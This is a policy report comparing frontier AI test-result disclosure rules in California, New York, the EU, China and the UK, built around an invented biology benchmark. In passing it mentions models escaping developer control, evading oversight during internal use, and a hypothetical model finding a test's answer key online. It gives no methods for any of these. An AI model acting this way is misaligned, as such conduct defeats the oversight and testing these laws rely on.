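# Public Disclosure and Confidential Reporting of Frontier AI Test Results: California, New York, the EU, China and the UK Compared

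## What do frontier model tests produce, and who could be shown the results?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run dangerous-capability tests to check whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example by assisting with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. The findings influence whether a company releases a model and with what safeguards, and governments disagree about who else should see them. California and New York require companies to publish some findings and file others in confidence. In the European Union (EU), detailed reports go to a supervisory body, the AI Office. China keeps its filing records within the government, and the United Kingdom relies on access that companies grant voluntarily.

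That list includes two American states rather than the United States as a whole because Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, as Keith reported on 2 December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). A pending House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state requirements on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), though one of its two sponsors proposed in November that stricter state laws should survive.

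Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York rewrote its RAISE Act in 2026 to align it with California's law, so the two now share most of their definitions. Both count a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Both define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The wording is nearly identical in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the Californian statute, and in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

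### What one test yields

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could replace an experienced biologist in advising someone who is trying to make a weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so the developer writes 100 short questions as a proxy. Each describes a failed routine procedure on a harmless bacterium and asks for the most likely cause. (The test and all its numbers are invented.) The developer reasons that laboratory work fails constantly, that an amateur without a mentor gets stuck, and that a model able to diagnose failures removes this obstacle. This reasoning is the test's threat model, and readers need it to interpret the score.

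*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a checklist of what companies should report about chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. It was drawn up after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. The checklist covers only how well a company reports a test, so a bad test would pass if it were fully reported.

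The developer runs the whole test five times, and the model gets 52, 55, 58, 59 and 61 questions right, for an average score of 57. A person or another model grades the answers, and short written answers leave room for generous marking. The checklist therefore includes the number and type of questions, the grading method, how far graders agreed, and the spread between runs. Small changes in format matter too. For its o3 model, OpenAI changed a public benchmark called ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues think such changes can improve a test, but an outsider who doesn't know about the change will compare the new score with old ones and draw the wrong conclusion.

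Whether 57 is a high score depends on how people do on the same test, so testers collect a human baseline. Here the developer pays 15 biologists with doctorates to take the test with internet access, and they average 55. If it had recruited first-year students instead, they might have averaged 20, and the developer could truthfully have announced that its model scored far above humans. In system cards, the public documents that describe a model's tests and safeguards, developers sometimes claim "above human average" performance without saying which humans they used for comparison.

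Scores vary most with elicitation, the effort that testers make to bring out a model's full ability. The version that customers will use refuses most of the questions and scores 12. A version without the training that makes it refuse scores 41 with one try per question. That same version reaches the 57 when it has a search tool, careful instructions and four attempts at each question, from which it picks its best answer. All three scores are accurate, and a press release could describe any of them as the score of "the model". A low score can reflect a real lack of ability, weak elicitation, or a safeguard that some user will later find a way around. A company that reports only the score with safeguards will make its model look less dangerous than it may turn out to be.

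Besides scores, tests produce transcripts, which are the full record of what the testers typed, what the model looked up and what it answered. Five runs of 100 questions, with four attempts at each question, make 2,000 attempts. Someone who read the transcripts might discover problems that the average score would not show, such as that the model had found the answer key online or that the grader had accepted vague answers.

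Staff then have to judge what the score means. The developer had set two thresholds in advance in its frontier AI framework, its published document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A score below 40 would rule out the worrying capability, and a score at or above the experts' average of 55 would rule it in. A score of 12 therefore rules the capability out, and 41 means the model needs more testing. A score of 57 rules the capability in, but only narrowly, and one of the five runs scored below 55. Reasonable staff could disagree about this, so the checklist includes what evidence would overturn the conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they had any notable disagreements.

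Last, the developer decides on safeguards. It treats the threshold as crossed, releases the model with a filter that blocks questions of this kind, and keeps the unfiltered version on restricted servers. Whether these safeguards are good enough depends on further tests of the filter.

The simplest tests are benchmarks. In a human uplift study, testers compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. Anthropic ran a controlled trial of this kind for Claude 4 on acquiring and planning bioweapons. In red-teaming, testers attack the model and its safeguards as an adversary would. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes evaluation as integral to a model's entire lifecycle, so results accumulate both after release and well before it, when only the company's own staff are using the model.

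### From one line to 2,000 transcripts

The developer in the example could disclose "the results" in any of these forms:

1. A sentence: "Our testing supports releasing the model with its current safeguards."
2. A score: "The released model scored 12% on a biology troubleshooting test. Experts scored 55%."
3. A full account of the method, with all three elicitation conditions, the spread between runs, a sample question, the make-up of the expert group, the threshold and the reasons for the decision.
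4. The 100 questions, the answer key and the 2,000 transcripts.

Each is accurate. The second is arguably worse than the first, because its number seems to settle the matter but comes from the least informative condition. The third gives a competent reader grounds to disagree with the developer's judgement. Only the fourth lets a reader check the grading, and an outsider would still need the version of the model that doesn't refuse to repeat the experiment. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even very detailed system cards have this limit, since they may rely on private model versions, tests or surrounding software.

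How much a regime informs people depends on the form of the results as well as on who receives them. A law that sent the second form to everyone would inform the world less than a law that sent the third form to a single competent office. System cards in 2025 fell short of the third form. They often omitted basic details of method, according to evidence that McCaslin and colleagues gathered from earlier reviews.

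The fourth form has its own drawbacks. The answer key to a real biological test might be a useful manual. Publishing the questions also spoils them for future tests, because later models may be trained on them.

### Who could be shown the results

The public is the widest audience, and it includes academics, journalists, customers and people with bad intentions. Specialists can find flaws in tests and propose better ones. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues for more detailed publication for this reason, while noting that several developers already share many details with selected bodies such as national AI safety institutes. Others can use the findings to prepare for a capability before it is widespread. Timing matters most for open-weight models because anyone can download and keep them, so an objection raised after release comes too late.

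A supervising agency is the government body with authority over the developer and, unlike an ordinary reader, it can demand more information and impose consequences. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In New York, the comparable body is a new office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which already runs a registration portal, according to National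 Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). How much an agency learns from a filing presumably depends on whether it employs people who can tell if a test score reflects a thorough attempt to draw out the model's abilities or a careless one.

Other government agencies have no authority over the developer but can act on the dangers its tests reveal. A health department could review its controls on laboratory supplies, and a cybersecurity agency could tell hospitals what to patch first. These agencies need the findings early and in a form they can use, but seldom need the test transcripts. The California and New York laws both let the office that receives incident reports pass them to other parts of government.

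Outside evaluators are researchers at government institutes or independent organisations who test models they did not build. With enough access, they can repeat a developer's test, try harder to draw out the model's capabilities, and perhaps raise the score from 57 to 70. Without it, they can only analyse public documents. New York's new state research centre at Binghamton University may be in this position for now, because it can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* (2026). For hazardous details, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave them out of the public document, show them to an independent third party such as an AI security institute, and publish that party's statement alongside its own account.

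Rival developers who saw the results could copy a better test or filter, which is good for safety, and if they all ran the same test, their scores would be comparable. They would also learn commercial secrets, such as what a competitor's model can do and which techniques bring out those capabilities. No publication rule can keep results from rivals, since they can read anything that is published. Drafters of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. In a group that small, a rival can probably guess whose incident an anonymised summary describes.

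### The vocabulary of disclosure

Publishing a document means putting it where anyone can read it, usually on the developer's website. Under the California and New York laws, the main published document is the transparency report, which a company issues when it deploys a new frontier model. A system card may serve as this report.

Confidential filing means giving a document to an agency that restricts who may read it. For example, California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must limit certain filings to staff with a specific need to know. In the EU, the fullest filing is the Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report), which companies that sign the code give to the AI Office. Researchers often call public system cards "model reports" too, which can cause confusion.

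A summary is a shorter account that the developer writes itself. Much of what the state laws require takes this form. They call for summaries of risk assessments and their results, but neither statute defines "summary", so it is unclear how close a company's summary may come to the one-sentence version above.

A developer redacts a document by removing passages before publishing it or handing it over. This normally leaves a visible gap, and both state laws require the developer to describe and justify the redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret. If the developer instead leaves a result out of a summary, readers see no sign that anything is missing, so someone shown only the score of 12 cannot tell that there was also a 57.

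Citizens and journalists can ordinarily request documents that an American state agency holds, which would eventually make many confidential filings public. A public-records exemption removes that right for the documents it covers, but it does not stop a developer from publishing the same text.

### The five jurisdictions in outline

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that the AI Act binds providers, while the code is one optional way to comply with it. The EU row depends on this distinction. The dates in that row come from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), and the date California's law took effect comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

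| Jurisdiction | Legal basis | Binding or voluntary | Main recipient | What the public sees | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 (2025) | Binding | The public; Cal OES for confidential filings | Frameworks, transparency reports, a yearly anonymised incident summary | In force since January 2026; first incident summary due from 1 January 2027 |
| New York | RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Binding | The public; the DFS office for confidential filings | Frameworks, transparency reports, a yearly anonymised incident summary from 2028 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration open |
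| EU | AI Act, with a Code of Practice | Act binding, code voluntary | AI Office | Summaries of frameworks and Model Reports, under limited conditions | Duties since August 2025; power to fine since August 2026 |
| China | Interim Measures on generative AI services (2023) | Binding | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Lists of services that have completed filing | In force |
| United Kingdom | No statute; agreements with developers | Voluntary | UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Whatever the institute and the developers choose to publish | Operating |

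## What must developers publish, and what do they file in confidence, in California and New York?

New York aligned its RAISE Act with California's SB 53, so most publication and filing duties are the same in both states. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the bill containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) gives the final wording on publication, and its *Reporting* (2026) gives the wording on confidential filing. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) lists no amendments to California's publication rules since their enactment, so they appear unchanged.

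Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has to report much less, and the main penalties in both laws apply only to large developers.

### The framework, and how much detail it needs

California and New York both require a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework covering the same ten topics. The framework describes how the developer sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, and how it reviews both before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. It also describes the developer's use of outside assessors and of national and industry standards. It explains how the developer protects unreleased models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft,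 responds to critical safety incidents, and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It also covers internal governance and the criteria for updating the framework.

Neither state sets the thresholds, so the developer in the earlier example, which treated a score of 55 on its biology test as dangerous, could lawfully have chosen 70. In September 2025 a committee of the California State Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures and required developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

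Once a developer has published its framework, however, it must comply with it, and a breach can cost up to $1 million in California. A company that chose a threshold of 55 must therefore keep to it. The rule also gives companies a reason to make vague commitments, because breaches of those are hard to prove.

For this reason, a small difference in wording might matter. California requires a framework that "describes how" the developer "approaches" the ten topics, while New York requires one that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* treats the two required frameworks as identical, which is right about the topics but overlooks the words "in detail". If a framework's only sentence on outside assessors is "We consult external experts where appropriate", it may be enough for California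 because it describes an approach, but it is hard to see how it would be detailed enough for New York.

Neither law defines how detailed a framework must be. A court might have to decide, since each state's attorney general enforces the law by suing, and New York's announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026 (National Law Review). The new DFS office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), could also settle the question by adopting rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, still lists the proper level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces at the start of implementation. Most companies will presumably publish one framework for both states. If they do, and if New York enforces its wording, Californians will get the more detailed version too.

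A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Read literally, this rule would let a company raise its biology threshold from 55 to 65, release a model on the same day that had scored 57, and wait four weeks to publish and explain the change. Readers could find the mismatch by comparing the release-day documents with the old framework, but only if those documents included the score.

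### The transparency report

A company must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A large developer's own framework determines what counts as substantial, so two companies could make the same update and only one would have to report on it.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish its website address, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of these items concerns dangerous capabilities, so a start-up with $400 million in revenue could release a model as capable as those of its largest rivals and satisfy both laws with a page that doesn't mention testing.

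A large developer must add summaries of four things:

1. the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its framework;
2. the results of those assessments;
3. the extent to which outside evaluators were involved;
4. the other steps it took to follow its framework for this model.

The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the first two of these. Besides a minimum scale of harm, the text in AGORA requires the model to give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". On a plain reading, helping with a weapon counts even if a human is in charge, but helping a criminal gang break into a power company doesn't count if the gang directs each step. A developer's framework may well cover assistance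 to human hackers anyway, but a company that wanted to keep those results out of its report would have an argument for doing so.

A system card or model card that contains all this satisfies both laws. California's law also encourages, but does not require, developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures, which expressly makes something like the checklist of McCaslin and colleagues optional. New York left this provision out, but that probably changes nothing in practice, since New York doesn't require best practice either.

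California's law also does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal government body. For example, if the Department of Defense commissioned a model under a contract that forbade the developer to publish the model's test results, the developer would not have to publish them.

### When a model counts as deployed

A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model. AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the amending bill on the New York State Senate's website both define deploying a model as making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving a third party access primarily to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count.

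Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January and its own engineers start using it to write code. In February, the developer gives UK AISI and a security firm access to the model to look for ways around its safeguards. In March, it gives 40 banks access so they can search their own software for weaknesses. In May, it releases the model to the public.

January involves no third party, and the February access is for evaluation, so neither month triggers a report. In March, the banks are third parties using the model for their own purposes. That looks like deployment, so the report would be due two months before the general release. But the developer might reply that it mainly wanted the banks' feedback. Whether March counts as deployment depends on the "primary purpose" of the access, and neither law specifies what evidence would establish it.

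Excluding evaluators makes sense. If giving UK AISI access to a model counted as deployment, the developer would have to publish its report before the institute began testing, so the report could not include the institute's findings. Some developers would probably respond by giving outsiders access later or not at all. But because neither evaluator access nor internal use counts as deployment, a company can use a powerful model for months before the public learns that it exists.

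### One system card and the four summaries

The hypothetical developer from the biology example shows how much discretion the four summaries leave. Suppose it publishes a thorough system card, and a hypothetical university laboratory has repeated the test and got a score of 60. The table compares the card's contents with what the developer could probably have left out.

| Summary required | What the card contains | What the law would probably let the developer leave out |
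|---|---|---|
| Assessments of catastrophic risk | The biology test, the reasoning behind it, the three elicitation conditions and the make-up of the expert group | The number of questions, the sample question, the grading method and the experts' qualifications |
| Results | Scores of 12, 41 and 57, the spread between runs, and the conclusion that the model crossed the threshold | Every score, provided that the summary conveys that the model crossed the threshold |
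| Involvement of outside evaluators | The laboratory's name, its two weeks of access to the version that doesn't refuse, and its score of 60 | The name, the score and whether the laboratory agreed with the developer |
| Other steps under the framework | The filter, the restricted servers and the safety committee's approval | Disagreements among staff and the time they had to interpret the results |

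The law requires developers to describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, which they can do without revealing the evaluators' conclusions. If an outside laboratory had written that a developer's test was badly designed, the developer could report only that the laboratory had taken part, though that might be misleading.

The earlier one-sentence disclosure, "Our testing supports releasing the model with its current safeguards", would probably fail, because it gives no result and doesn't mention outside evaluators. The developer could easily fix it with four sentences: "We tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. It reached the threshold in our framework. An outside laboratory took part in the testing. We added a filter before release." These arguably contain all four summaries. They would tell the public the important fact that the company considers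 its own model dangerous without the filter, but they would give a specialist almost nothing to check.

The developer could also leave out whole subjects. Tests of whether a model gives bad medical advice or treats job applicants unfairly fall outside the laws' definition of catastrophic risk, so a company that stopped publishing those results would break neither law.

### False and misleading statements

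The main limit on selective summaries is the ban on materially false or misleading statements. It covers what any frontier developer says about catastrophic risk from its models and how it manages that risk. For large developers, it also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban isn't confined to transparency reports, so it should also apply to blog posts, interviews and confidential filings.

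A press release could truthfully give the model's score as 12 and omit the 57. That omission is hard to call immaterial, because the 57 crossed the company's own threshold and a reader who saw only the 12 would conclude that the model lacked an ability it has. The developer could argue that customers care about the version they will use, which scored 12. If the undisclosed score had been 20, still far below the threshold, the case for calling the press release misleading would be weak.

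A statement is exempt from the ban if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Both conditions must be met, so an honest employee's careless claim would not qualify, nor would a plausible claim made to deceive. According to the California State Assembly committee's analysis, the exception was added late to the California bill, as one of several changes that softened the text. It will protect developers most where the science is unsettled. For example, staff who reasonably believe that a score of 41 rules out serious danger can publish that view, even if later work shows they were wrong.

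An outsider can rarely tell whether a statement is misleading, because the evidence is usually a result the company didn't publish. The attorney general would need a tip from an employee, a leak, or a conflicting result from someone else who tested the model.

### Summaries of the risks from internal use

The public framework describes how a large developer handles the risks of using its models internally. In California, the developer also sends Cal OES a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and in New York it will send the same to DIGIT.

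An earlier version of SB 53 would have made these assessments public. Amendments replaced that requirement with confidential summaries, according to the California State Assembly analysis. The Legislature's reason, given in the final section of the Act, is that these filings, like incident reports and reports from employees, may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. This reason is convincing for incident reports but less so for internal-use summaries, because the developer writes the summary and could leave out anything hazardous, as it already does in its public report.

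Developers must summarise "any assessment" of internal use, but neither law directly orders them to carry out assessments at set intervals. A company's framework has to explain its approach to these assessments, and the company then has to follow it. A company that promised one assessment a year would have only one to summarise each year, even if it filed every three months. A careful company that assessed each new internal model would send the state far more than one that rarely did assessments.

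Both states require developers to file every three months by default. In California the developer may set another reasonable schedule by notifying Cal OES in writing. Cal OES has no right to refuse, so if a company chose to file once a year, the state would have to accept that or argue that it was unreasonable. In New York the developer may only request a different schedule, and the three-month default applies unless DIGIT agrees to the change.

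New York's guidance is more specific than its statute. DFS expects each summary within 30 days of the end of a calendar quarter, according to National Law Review, so the summary for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April. A developer that starts using a powerful new model internally on 2 January could therefore wait 118 days before telling DIGIT about the risks. If it released the model in that time, its public transparency report would come out before the confidential summary. If a developer keeps its best models in-house for longer, the summary could be the only document about them that leaves the company.

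Both states require their office to review the incident reports that developers submit, but neither law requires the office to review internal-use summaries. Neither law expressly lets the office demand the full assessment behind a summary, either. Staff can still read what they receive and ask questions. Each large developer must give DIGIT the names of three contacts, including one responsible for receiving DIGIT's inquiries, but the law does not require the developer to answer them.

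DIGIT may be able to fill some of these gaps itself. Under the amending bill on the New York State Senate's website, it can adopt rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as follow-up information after an incident, if they would help safety and transparency. Cal OES has no comparable power. It can adopt regulations that accept federal incident-reporting standards in place of California's, but requiring fuller summaries would probably take new legislation.

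### Who may read the filings

Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to restrict internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know, while DIGIT must take "all reasonable precautions" to restrict them to staff authorised to know. California's rule looks stricter because an official there needs a reason to see the particular information, whereas DIGIT can decide whom to authorise. If DIGIT authorised only a few people, though, access would be about as limited as in California.

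The states differ more over what the office can pass on. In California, Cal OES or the Attorney General may send incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but the list doesn't include internal-use summaries. Suppose a company reports in a summary that its internal model can design dangerous viruses and that hundreds of employees can use it without a filter. Cal OES might want to tell the state's public health department, but the Act doesn't expressly permit this, and the need-to-know rule weighs against it. A lawyer could argue that a health official needs to know, but a Cal OES official worried about breaking the confidentiality rule might say nothing. Cal OES could pass on an incident report if the danger had already produced a critical safety incident, but the summary is most useful before one occurs.

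DIGIT may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other governmental entities, and the law doesn't limit it to New York agencies. The law's suggested reasons for sharing include the severity of an incident, continuing risks and the need to coordinate. DIGIT must also consider sending the documents to New York's attorney general, who could compare a private summary with the company's public statements.

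Before passing on reports, California's officials "shall strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. New York's office "may consider" the same risks, "at its discretion". Forwarding a report without considering trade secrets would therefore break the law in California but not in New York. Neither provision stops an official from forwarding a report after weighing the risks. The difference is likely to matter in borderline cases, where a cautious lawyer at Cal OES would have a statutory reason to hold a report back, while a lawyer at DIGIT would have several statutory reasons to send it.

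Journalists and other citizens can't obtain the filings through a state records request. California exempts incident reports, internal-use reports and employees' reports from its Public Records Act. New York exempts incident reports and internal-use reports, including those that DIGIT passes to other governmental entities. However, a state can't control copies held by federal agencies, which are subject to federal records law. A developer worried about exposure might therefore care which agencies receive its documents.

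### A wrong section number in New York's exemption

New York's exemption appears to contain a drafting mistake. For internal-use reports, it cites section 1421, which covers frameworks and transparency reports, and those are public anyway. The duty to file internal-use summaries is in section 1422. California's law puts the filing duty in the same section as its publication rules, and its exemption correctly cites that section. New York's drafters probably copied this structure but moved the filing duty to a different section without changing the reference. The mistake was in the amending bill and remains in the New York State Senate's most recent version of the law, dated 3 April 2026.

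The exemption probably covers the summaries. A journalist who wanted them could argue otherwise, since developers file nothing about internal use under section 1421. But section 1421 requires the framework to cover the assessment of internal-use risks, so a court could read the exemption as protecting reports of assessments carried out under that framework, even if the duty to file those reports appears in another section. The journalist's reading would leave this part of the exemption with nothing to protect. It would also be hard to reconcile with section 1422, which requires DIGIT to let developers submit the summaries confidentially and to restrict who sees them.

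So the mistake is unlikely to make the summaries public. It could still give someone grounds for a lawsuit, and a company worried about disclosure might write a vaguer summary until the legislature corrects the number.

### Reports from employees

California gives some employees a protected way to report problems, such as a company's summary leaving out the score of 57. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It applies when they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem, but not when they talk to a journalist. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act's rules on frontier developers.

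The developer must not retaliate or use a contract to stop such a report. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made the report every month on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It need not share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses.

The protection doesn't cover contractors. An amendment removed them from the bill, according to the California State Assembly analysis. That could matter if a developer hires outside specialists to attack its models, because they may see results that most employees don't. This part of the law also doesn't cover an engineer who happens to find a hidden result but has no responsibility for safety, although the Act preserves the protection that California's general whistleblower law gives to all employees.

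New York's amending bill has no equivalent provision. Anyone there may report a suspected critical safety incident to DIGIT, but an omitted test score usually won't qualify as one. An employee who reports an omitted score has to rely on whatever protection the state's general employment law offers. This is arguably the largest difference between the two laws on confidential reporting, because neither office has another obvious way to discover that a summary is incomplete.

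### Yearly reports and what is known of filings so far

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send California's Legislature and Governor an anonymised, aggregated report each year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must produce a similar report on what employees have disclosed. The first report from New York's DIGIT is due from 1 January 2028. Neither state's law requires the office to post its incident report online, but neither exempts the report from records requests, so the public should be able to read it.

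The figures will include only incidents that an office has reviewed. Both offices must review what developers submit, but they may choose whether to review reports from the public, so some of those reports may never be counted. If Cal OES reviewed only two incidents in a year, keeping the companies anonymous might require descriptions so vague that readers would learn nothing.

California's incident report doesn't have to cover internal-use summaries, so the public may never learn how many companies filed them. DIGIT has more freedom because its report must include, in addition to incidents, any information DIGIT considers relevant to the safety of frontier models and any changes to the law it recommends. DIGIT could, for example, reveal that most large developers were internally using models that had crossed a biological threshold, without naming the developers. It must leave out anything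 that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

There is little public information about what companies filed in 2026. Developers and members of the public send reports to Cal OES through a secure portal. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the portal and invites confidential incident reports and periodic summaries of internal-use risk, but gives no figures for either. A large developer that kept to the three-month default and had assessments to summarise should have filed about three times by early December, but outsiders can't check whether any did.

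Cal OES may not learn much from the incident form. The law requires the form to have fields for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. It doesn't require fields for test results, logs or the model's name. Ziosi and her co-authors write that California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to strengthen the expertise available for evaluating AI systems. Michael Chen, one of the co-authors, has since joined Cal OES, so the office has at least one person who has studied how to read such filings.

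California may also change who has to file. By 1 January 2027 its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. In *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department invited comments until 1 June 2026. Any new definition would need the Legislature's approval.

New York has no filings to report yet. Its registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register before the law takes effect, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Each company must give its addresses, main owners and contacts, and DIGIT must publish a list of the large developers that have registered. The state's new research centre at Binghamton will help DIGIT review safety frameworks. California has no register of large developers, so readers have to check company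 websites one by one for published frameworks to find out which companies accept that the state's law applies to them.

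## What does the EU AI Office receive, and how much of it does the public see?

The hypothetical developer could probably satisfy California and New York with four short sentences about its biology test. If it had signed the EU's code, it would have to give the AI Office the scores of 12, 41 and 57, explain how it obtained each one, and attach samples of the model's answers. The public might see very little of this, because the code requires publication only under certain conditions.

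### A binding law and a voluntary code

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, including on how they tested the model, and to give it to the AI Office on request. Publishing it is only recommended, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under Article 55, providers of models with "systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones, must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, but it doesn't require them to publish the results of safety tests.

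The Act doesn't specify how much detail the AI Office should get about those tests. The code's Safety and Security chapter fills this gap with ten commitments. The Commission publishes the chapter on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and accepts the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

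In September 2026, the Commission's list of code of practice signatories had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*), and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was on the list. Many of the 21 will probably never file a Model Report, because the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signing that chapter is optional for companies that neither have nor plan to build such a model.

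Companies that refuse to sign the code lose the legal certainty that signatories get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). They still have to comply with Articles 53 and 55 and show the Commission by other means that they do, but there is no fixed form for this. Meta, for example, could send the AI Office a comparison of its practices with the code's measures that explains each difference, or a report just like a Model Report. Because non-signatories haven't promised to deliver particular test results by a particular date, the AI Office may have to ask for them.

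### Inside the Model Report

Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the chapter list what a Model Report must contain, and Measure 7.6 covers updates.

Under Measure 7.1, the company describes the model's architecture and training, the versions it will release or use, and how it intends the model to behave. This includes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything. The company must also describe how it has used the model so far, including any use in building, overseeing or testing other models.

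Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification for accepting the model's risks. The developer in the example would have to explain why a model that scored 57 without the filter is acceptable with it, and how large a safety margin it left for mistakes such as weak elicitation. It would also have to describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, for instance if someone found a reliable way around the filter. It would also have to describe how it made the decision and whether outsiders, such as a government or an independent evaluator, influenced it.

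The test results themselves come under Measure 7.3. A company must provide "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks" and describe:

- how it conducted each evaluation and which tasks it used;
- how it scored the answers;
- how it elicited the model's abilities;
- how the scores compare with human baselines, where these exist, and across model versions and test settings.

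The last item would prevent the developer from reporting the 12 and leaving out the 57. A separate item requires the developer to compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk from the fully elicited model. The developer still chooses which evaluations are "relevant", but it would struggle to argue that an evaluation with a score above its own danger threshold is irrelevant.

The developer must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples could easily miss a problem. If the model had found the answer key online in 100 of the 2,000 attempts in the biology test, the chance that five random samples would include at least one of those attempts is about 23%. With 100 samples it would be more than 99%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter (Samwald et al.) also requires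 developers to hand over any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk. A developer that had noticed the cheating would therefore have to include an example. If it hadn't noticed, the AI Office would probably need to ask for more samples to find out.

The report describes what access and resources the company gave its own testers and any independent ones, which helps a reader judge whether a low score reflects weak elicitation. Measure 7.4 adds any available reports by the outside evaluators. If the university laboratory had written up its score of 60, the AI Office should get that document as well as the developer's account of it. There is an exception for existing confidentiality obligations, which could matter a lot if the developer had required the laboratory to sign a strict contract. A company that used no independent evaluator has to justify that choice.

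Under Measure 7.3, the company also describes each safety measure and its limitations, and how it protects the model from theft. It outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, how later models may differ in capabilities, and what new safeguards it intends to add. This outline would be valuable to competitors. It also allows a regulator to make some preparation for a new capability before the model that has it arrives.

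Measure 7.5 covers discoveries that could change the risks more widely. For example, a company might find a much cheaper way to train powerful models, or notice that the reasoning its model writes before answering has become harder for people to follow. Either discovery could make today's tests or safeguards less reliable, though neither is a test result in the ordinary sense.

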